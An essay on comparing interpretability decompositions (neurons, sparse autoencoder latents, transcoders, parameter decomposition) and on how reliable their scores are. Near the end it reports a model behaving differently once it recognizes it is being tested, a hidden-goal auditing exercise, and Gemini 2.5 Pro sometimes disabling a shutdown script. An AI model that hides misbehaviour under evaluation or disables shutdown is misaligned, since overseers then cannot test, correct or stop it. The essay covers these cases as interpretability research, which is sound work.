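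Paying per refutation would also encourage teams to spend their time on a dictionary's labels rather than its ontology, and a deposit wouldn't fix this. A dictionary may have 131,000 labels, many of them easy to refute, but it assumes only one ontology. To correct the incentive, the lab would have to pay more for refutations that affect more work, but the amount of work affected is harder to judge than the number of refutations and easier to dispute.

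Pairing an agent that defends a claim with one that attacks it should produce fewer spurious refutations, because the defender can answer. Some evidence suggests that a second agent helps. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented results, and the lead agent, which had been told to double-check, caught all five. But an attacker built on the same model as the defender might share its mistakes. Among Eulig's agents, three of the five that worked without hints independently made the same mistake in defining a measurement. The pair also needs a judge, and a judge that relies on the accepted answer would often favour the wrong side. Attackers would be more useful if they could run experiments and were allowed to reject the dictionary as well as the label.

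Registering predictions in advance limits what both sides can do after seeing the results. Some psychology journals offer registered reports, which guarantee publication whatever the outcome. According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, 44 per cent of 71 registered reports had positive results, compared with 96 per cent of 152 ordinary papers. Researchers who choose the format may be testing riskier ideas, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

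Agents may need a similar rule. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), agents without such a rule went from hypotheses to tests but never stated how strongly they believed a hypothesis and then revised that belief. Under a protocol that recorded their belief in each hypothesis when they proposed it and tied every later change to particular evidence, agents reversed their beliefs in both directions. The protocol makes the agents' reasoning easier to check, but this doesn't show that their conclusions were more accurate.

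Labs should also publish tests that fail to refute anything. Ten refutations mean much more if they come from 20 tests than from 500, and readers can't tell which without the full record. Failed attempts to refute a dictionary are also evidence in its favour, unless the tests all miss the same errors. Agents can log every run automatically, but many developers don't share the logs. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that 83 per cent of systems release their code but only 38 per cent release random seeds and execution traces.

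Paying for well-designed tests regardless of their results is probably the most promising arrangement. A refuting team would then gain nothing from a false alarm, and it wouldn't need a payment 35 times larger to make up for its low success rate. The lab would still have to recognize a well-designed test, and the human graders agreed least on that judgment. The lab could measure test quality directly by mixing sound dictionaries with copies that contain planted flaws, then paying the team according to how many flaws its tests catch and how rarely they flag the sound dictionaries.

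## Comparing rival decompositions when the right answer is unknown

To plant flaws in sound dictionaries, a lab needs dictionaries it knows to be sound, and nobody has one for a real language model. Agents could instead train every serious kind of unit on the same networks and score them all, and a mistaken ontology might then score worse than its rivals. This depends on whether any score can identify the right decomposition when nobody knows which one it is.

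### The rivals

Neurons are already part of the network, so they need no separate training. Researchers now often count a neuron's positive and negative activations as two units. SAE latents, which most of the field has studied, come from training a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct the activations at one point in the network.

Each layer of a language model contains a block of neurons called an MLP, which turns one list of activations into another. A transcoder takes the same input as the MLP and is trained to reproduce its output through a sparse code, in which only a few latents are active at a time. Each latent pairs a direction it reads from the input with a direction it writes to the output. In a cross-layer transcoder, one latent can write to several later layers.

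Parameter decomposition splits the network's weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, present a version called VPD, which writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece reads one direction, v, and writes another, u. Training optimizes the pieces so that each input needs only a few of them and the network still works when any combination of the others is switched off, even one chosen adversarially to do the most damage. The method works on attention layers as well as MLPs, and its pieces usually span several attention heads.

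The last rival is the multi-dimensional subspace, a group of dimensions that can only be interpreted together. One example is a plane in which the angle represents a quantity, since neither axis means anything alone. The recurring groups of dimensions behind unstable SAE latents may be another.

Sometimes several of these descriptions fit one mechanism. Earlier researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons that write periodic patterns into a small subspace. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found transcoder latents that match those neurons. Removing the latents' contributions cut the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent. Neurons, a subspace and latents all describe the same addition, and it isn't obvious that only one of them is the real unit.

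### A fair comparison, step by step

1. Choose the network, the layers and the behaviours before anyone has results, and use the same ones for every rival.
2. Give each rival the same computing budget and the same number of tuning attempts, and train it from several seeds.
3. Match the rivals on how many units are active at once, or compare them over a range of sparsity levels.
4. Put each decomposition in place of the part of the network it describes, and measure how far the network's predictions change. Then alter single units and check the effects against predictions written beforehand.
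5. Score everything on texts and behaviours that nobody used for training or tuning.
6. Run the same procedure on controls, including a network with random weights and a network whose parts the experimenters know.

The number of active units is hard to match across decompositions because their units cover different amounts of the network. An MLP has two weight matrices, so a VPD decomposition with 50 active pieces per matrix uses 100 for the whole MLP, while a transcoder with 50 active latents uses 50. A cross-layer latent counts once but affects several layers. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore report active units per module, active units per MLP output, and the total number of parameters in the active units.

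There are also several things to score:

| Score | What it measures | How a wrong decomposition can do well |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | How accurately the units rebuild the activations | Mixed units can rebuild common patterns |
| Sparsity | How few units are active on each input | Every combination of features can have its own unit |
| Description length | How many bits it takes to state which units are active, sometimes plus the size of the dictionary | The result depends on the code and on what it counts |
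| Steering | Whether changing a unit changes the output as predicted | A mixed unit can still push the output the right way |
| Circuit faithfulness | How well the network's predictions survive when the units replace the original part | Extra training can match the output without matching the steps |

### Four colored shapes

The network from the Apollo post, which processes red and blue squares and circles, is small enough that we can calculate the scores by hand. Suppose each activation is the sum of a color direction and a shape direction, and the four directions are mutually perpendicular and have length 1. Dictionary A, which is correct by construction, has four latents, for red, blue, square and circle, and two are active on each input. Dictionary B also has four latents, one for each combination of color and shape, and only one is active on each input.

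| Score | Dictionary A | Dictionary B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Active latents per input | 2 | 1 | B |
| Description length per input | 2 bits | 2 bits | Tie |
| Share of a held-out combination that the dictionary misses | 0 | 50% | A |

The description lengths tie because A needs one bit for the color and one for the shape, while B needs two bits to pick one of four combinations. This assumes that A's code uses the fact that each input has exactly one color and one shape. If the code used only the fact that two of A's four latents are active, it would have to distinguish six possible pairs, which takes 2.6 bits, and B would win. With ten colors, ten shapes and ten sizes, either scheme would need about 10 bits per input, but B's dictionary would be over 30 times as large as A's. If the score includes the bits needed to store the dictionary, A wins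 easily. The choice of what to count can therefore determine which decomposition wins.

For the last row, the training data contains no blue circles. A learns "blue" from blue squares and "circle" from red circles, so it can rebuild a blue circle exactly. B has no latent for blue circles. Latents can't have negative strengths, so B's closest reconstruction is half a blue square plus half a red circle, which leaves half of the blue circle's squared length unexplained.

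This test works because A could have failed it. If the network stored blue circles in their own direction, A would miss them too. But the test supports a kind of unit, not one particular dictionary. Adding any fixed vector to both color directions and subtracting it from both shape directions leaves every sum of a color and a shape the same, so infinitely many altered dictionaries pass as well.

### What head-to-head comparisons have found

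Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders in models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. To put them on an equal footing, they kept only the strongest neuron activations at each token and set the rest to zero. Which unit came out ahead depended on the test:

| Test | Better result |
|---|---|
| Rebuilding the MLP's output | Transcoders |
| Preserving the model's predictions, after tuning | Neurons |
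| Classifying texts from a few units | Neurons, or a tie, in all eight comparisons |
| Having a unit for a particular two-word phrase | Transcoders |
| Coherence of a unit's strongest activations | About equal |
| Coherence over the full range of activations | Transcoders |

Without tuning, the neurons did worse than the transcoders at preserving the model's predictions. They overtook the transcoders after Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a linear correction to the pruned MLP's output, partly on how well it preserved those predictions. Transcoders usually train only to rebuild the MLP's output, so the correction gave the neurons some advantage in this comparison. Still, further corrections that improved reconstruction did not improve the predictions, which suggests that some of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on the model's behaviour.

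A neuron can distinguish texts that contain a phrase from texts that don't by responding to something that accompanies the phrase. On 1,500 two-word phrases, the best neurons separated the two sets of texts with a mean score of 0.988 out of 1. But when Shabalin and Piotrowski looked at the text that activated each chosen unit most, the transcoder latent was responding to the right phrase 75.6 per cent of the time and the neuron almost never was. Anyone who relied on the classification score alone would have wrongly concluded that neurons represent these phrases nearly as well as latents do.

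They also found that many of the latents closely match a single neuron. In late layers, these latents account for roughly half or more of all latent activations in most of the transcoders. The other latents are less likely to reappear when a transcoder is retrained with a different seed. In a transcoder with a million latents, only about 22,000 reappeared, close to the 20,480 neuron units in the same layer. At every smaller size, most of the latents that reappeared matched a neuron.

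This is good evidence for including neurons in any comparison, but stability can't decide the result, because nobody retrains neurons and they would win automatically. Some latents that don't match a neuron also seem useful. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three neurons that each respond to several things, and transcoder latents that combine a few neurons pick out red more cleanly. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how much the model itself uses such combinations.

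Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders on a language model of 67 million parameters. They replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much worse the model predicted text. For a given sparsity, VPD worsened predictions less than either kind of transcoder, under all three ways of counting active units. However, VPD trains on the model's final output, which is what the test measured, whereas the transcoders had trained on each layer's activations. When all the methods were trained and tested on the same objective, VPD no longer led. It did perform better than the others when the training objective and the test differed.

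The evidence for VPD is stronger on feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half the usual number to four times as many, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The transcoders used more latents whenever more were available. A method that uses about the same number of pieces regardless of how many are available may be finding structure that exists in the network. The pieces could still be wrong, though, and VPD fails its own strictest test. If an adversary gets 20 steps to choose which supposedly unneeded pieces to switch off, the divergence from the original model's predictions is 0.83. With 160 steps it is 25, which amounts to total failure. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable, so researchers still have to decide how much robustness a correct decomposition should have.

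### How reliable the scores are

These comparisons involve one or two rivals at a time, and agents could run far larger ones. Before paying for that, a lab would want to know whether the scores can rank even two SAEs correctly. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six scores from SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. Two of them did badly:

- Targeted probe perturbation switches off the latents most closely tied to one class, such as a profession, and checks that only the classifier for that class gets worse.
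- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for instance data in which every doctor is a man. It switches off the latents tied to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

Chanin first scored the same SAE five times with different seeds. At one common setting, its perturbation score averaged 0.094, with a standard deviation of 0.021. Telling two SAEs apart from a single run of each would therefore require a difference of 0.083, which is almost as large as the average score. With the best classification score, which uses 113 datasets, a difference of 0.004 to 0.008 is enough.

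He then saved SAEs at many points during training. At one setting, both weak scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. He also trained four slightly different versions of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each. On many scores, a different version scored best for each seed. Only 7 of 34 measurements reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those measured reconstruction.

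Finally, Chanin tested the scores on artificial activations with 16,384 planted features, some of which could occur only when a more general feature did. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each and added a perfect "oracle" whose latents were the 4,096 most common features. Spurious correlation removal ranked 11 of the trained SAEs above the oracle. The perturbation score was almost uncorrelated with how closely an SAE's latents matched the planted features. Classifying from a few latents did much better, with correlations of up to 0.87. It can identify poor SAEs, but it hardly distinguishes decent ones from excellent ones. Its accuracy for single features was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, although the average similarity between their latents and the planted features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

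Automated labour would solve only part of this problem, because it reduces the noise in a score without making the score valid. An agent could easily average about nine runs of each SAE, enough to detect a difference of 0.02 in the perturbation score. But it would then have a precise measurement of something almost unrelated to finding the right features.

The audit is more encouraging for comparisons between very different units than for small improvements. The scores' rankings agreed moderately when the SAEs had clearly different designs, with an average correlation of 0.44, but the average was only 0.08 among the similar Matryoshka SAEs. Neurons, latents and weight pieces differ more than any two SAEs do. But agreement between scores helps only if they don't share a bias towards one kind of unit. Chanin also used a single language model for most of the audit, and couldn't check label scores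 or causal editing against planted features, because both need real language.

### Networks whose parts are known

The oracle was possible because Chanin worked with data whose features he knew. Researchers can also build whole networks whose inner workings they know. Tracr, a tool that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Every variable in the program has a known place in the network, but the weights look nothing like those that training produces. InterpBench, from 2024, reduces that difference by training transformers under a constraint that makes chosen components carry out the steps of a known algorithm.

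*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a network whose MLP output is, by design, a sum of a few known directions, one for each active neuron. The paper compares how well an SAE and a transcoder recover those directions. The transcoder's final error was 3.8 times lower than the SAE's, and its directions were 53 per cent closer to the true ones. The comparison is clear because the true directions are known, which they are not in a real language model.

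Planting a known answer in a test requires assuming what form the true units take. In the sparse transformer, the true units are tied to neurons, so the neurons would have scored perfectly. Chanin's artificial activations are sparse sums of directions, as SAEs assume, and don't come from a network with neurons. A compiled Tracr model gives each variable its own dimensions, so it has no superposition unless someone compresses it afterwards. Each of these tests can show that a method fails even under conditions that suit it, as most SAE designs did in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, but none can show which of these artificial cases a real model resembles.

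A better use of planted networks would be to test the comparison itself. Agents could build a few hundred networks that compute with sparse directions, single neurons, curved surfaces or mechanisms spread over several attention heads, then run the full comparison on each and count how often the right kind of unit scores highest. A score would deserve some trust on a real model if it usually ranked the right kind first across all these networks, but would be useless if it always ranked SAEs first, however precise it was. This testing would be tedious for people but fairly easy for agents. It would guard against a bias towards one ontology, though not against the possibility that real networks use a kind of unit that nobody has thought to plant.

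### When several explanations are equally good

Researchers don't know the right answer, and there may be more than one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that the researchers could list every possible explanation of a certain type. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

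A network can compute XOR in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1, but not both. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and accept either. These procedures always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps, so it should be possible to look inside the network and see which it uses.

Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations of the network in two ways. First, they listed every part of the network that could compute XOR by itself, and found 85 such circuits. For each circuit, they listed the logical operations its neurons could be performing, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations. Second, they started from two candidate procedures and searched for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as the procedure required. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure.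 In total, the network had 45,702 explanations that met the field's own criteria, most of them incompatible.

Some of the ambiguity comes from choosing when a neuron counts as "on". Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both its inputs are 0, 0.4 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. With a threshold of 0.2, the neuron computes "at least one", but with a threshold of 0.7 it computes "both". The neuron's activations don't determine which threshold is right, although the way later neurons use them might.

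As hidden layer size increased from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits. All these explanations use neurons as their basic unit, and allowing latents or subspaces as well would add more.

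Real language models might be less ambiguous. When Méloux and colleagues trained one small network on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, up to about four operations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect less ambiguity. It proves that if two networks solve a hard enough task and make real use of their nonlinear steps, then layers that match up to a linear transformation must also match neuron by neuron, apart from order and scale. That would make neurons a natural unit, but someone would still have to show that language models meet these conditions.

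### Maps that can fit anything

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows a drawback of using more flexible units, which seem a natural choice if neurons are too rigid and single directions may be too. The paper studies causal abstraction, a strict standard under which an algorithm explains a network if changing the algorithm's variables always has the same effect as changing the matching parts of the network.

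A simple algorithm for the sentences about Mary and John has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear. To test whether a network uses this algorithm, researchers train a map that translates a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the variable. They copy those coordinates from one sentence into another, translate the result back into activations, and run the rest of the network. The score is the share of cases in which the network then gives the same name as the algorithm would after the same swap.

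Researchers normally allow only linear maps, which means assuming that the variable lies along certain directions. Sutter and colleagues removed that limit and proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. One assumption is that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer. A sufficiently flexible map can then identify the input from its activations, run the algorithm itself, and write back activations that produce the desired answer, so a perfect match can come from the map's computation rather than the network's.

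This happens in practice too. Sutter and colleagues used a flexible map to match the name-order algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. So when researchers compare decompositions, a more flexible kind of unit will tend to fit better whether or not it is right. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) reports the same trade-off in comparisons of neural networks as models of biological representation, where more flexible fitting improved predictions but made it harder to tell which model was correct.

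Held-out tests can catch some of this, as they did with the blue circles. Sutter and colleagues' flexible map, for example, did badly when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. A random network is also a useful control.

Going back to linear maps helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. In the largest Pythia model tested, the linear map's score rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, as a sensible measure should. Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't turn this intuition into a justification. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can find variables that a network doesn't use. Its example adds a neuron that affects nothing to a model that makes verbs agree with their subjects.

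Suppose the inert neuron is 3 for a masculine subject and −3 for a feminine one, and a second direction, which controls the verb, is 1 for plural and −1 for singular. A feminine singular subject gives (−3, −1) and a masculine singular one gives (3, −1). If we treat the diagonal between the two axes as the "gender" variable and copy its value from the masculine sentence to the feminine one, both coordinates rise by 3, to (0, 2), and the verb becomes plural. Gender then seems to control the verb, although the network never uses it. Checking whether the inert neuron has any effect by itself would expose this mistake, which a score based only on the swap would miss.

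### Ruling candidates out

One reply is that researchers can use a comparison to rule out wrong decompositions without knowing which one is right, and an ontology error does less damage once they know which units to stop using.

The examples give this reply some support. A held-out combination rules out dictionary B whether or not anyone knows about dictionary A, and unfamiliar names rule out a map that memorized its training set. How quickly elimination works depends on the choice of tests. Suppose 45,702 explanations survive, as in the XOR network. Getting down to one takes about 1,070 tests if each rules out 1 per cent of those that remain, but only 16 if each rules out half. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* recommends choosing inputs on which the candidates' predictions differ most, and agents could search for such inputs automatically. Explanations that make the same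 prediction in every possible test would all survive, but it matters less which of those a researcher uses.

One weakness of elimination, when the candidates are kinds of unit, is that a failed test rejects only a particular dictionary, and supporters of that kind of unit can always train another. After B fails on blue circles, for example, someone can add a latent for blue circles. The only protection is to freeze the dictionary before choosing the test and to count the repairs made afterward. With 1,000 combinations of color, shape and size, there would soon be enough repairs to count against the theory.

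Researchers can also easily reject a whole kind of unit because of one poor version. When Korznikov and colleagues made all the planted features equally common, only one of the four SAE designs worked, and anyone who had tried only the other three might have given up on SAEs for that data. Researchers should therefore reject a kind of unit only after several reasonably tuned designs have failed. Even then, the comparison can only identify the best of the units that people have proposed.

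### Judging by use

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind offer a more radical reply, which is to stop asking which decomposition is true. They recommend choosing a real goal, finding a task on today's models that tracks progress towards it, and using whichever method performs best on that task, even one that ignores the model's internals. In a companion post, the team adds that interpretability can have a significant impact without anything close to complete understanding.

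SAEs are their main example. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by reconstruction and sparsity. Several designs improved those numbers, but Nanda and colleagues found it unclear what the improvement meant, since no one could say how much error was acceptable or what lower error would make possible. They learned more from practical tasks, such as the test on harmful requests, and doubt they could have confidently given SAEs a lower priority without those tasks.

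Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, but it had also become better at recognizing that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. This result was useful whether or not the direction is one of the network's basic units, and SAE latents did no better than the simpler method.

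This approach avoids some of the problems with the scores. A reconstruction error of 0.2 has no obvious meaning, but most people can see why catching more harmful requests matters. The approach also limits the damage from a mistaken ontology, because a team that never assumed its latents were real can drop them when something else works better.

But the choice of task can decide the winner, just as the choice of score did. If the task is to detect blue squares, dictionary B is ideal because a single latent detects them. If the task is to recolor a shape that B has never seen in that color, only A works. A lab could run a thousand comparisons on detection tasks and become very confident in B. Nanda and colleagues recognize the general danger and give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. Such a detector would do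 very well on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the whole practice of judging interpretability by a chosen downstream metric. A commenter on the original post objects more broadly that nobody could have foreseen the practical value of the most important scientific discoveries.

These criticisms are strongest where people want interpretability to warn them about something unexpected. They have no benchmark for what they don't expect, and a decomposition may do well on familiar tasks because of shortcuts that stop working when the model changes. For that purpose, it does matter whether the units are the ones the network uses, and usefulness today is only indirect evidence of that.

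Some tasks come closer to testing understanding. Nanda and colleagues point to an experiment in which one team trained a hidden goal into a model and other researchers tried to discover it. The organizers know the right answer, which is a fact about the model's behaviour and doesn't depend on dividing the model into latents, neurons or any other unit. A lab could give the same agents neurons for some of these models, SAE latents for others and weight pieces for the rest, with equal budgets, and count how often they find the goal.

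If agents succeeded 60 per cent of the time with neurons and 50 per cent with latents, the lab would need about 385 investigations of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. People would never do that many, but agents could. Some of the agents should have no access to the model's internals, because reading a model's written reasoning and changing its prompt can be enough to explain its behaviour. Nanda and colleagues used these methods to investigate why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, and found that the cause was confusion about which instruction took priority. If agents working this way found the hidden goals as often as the others did, the experiment wouldn't show which decomposition is best.
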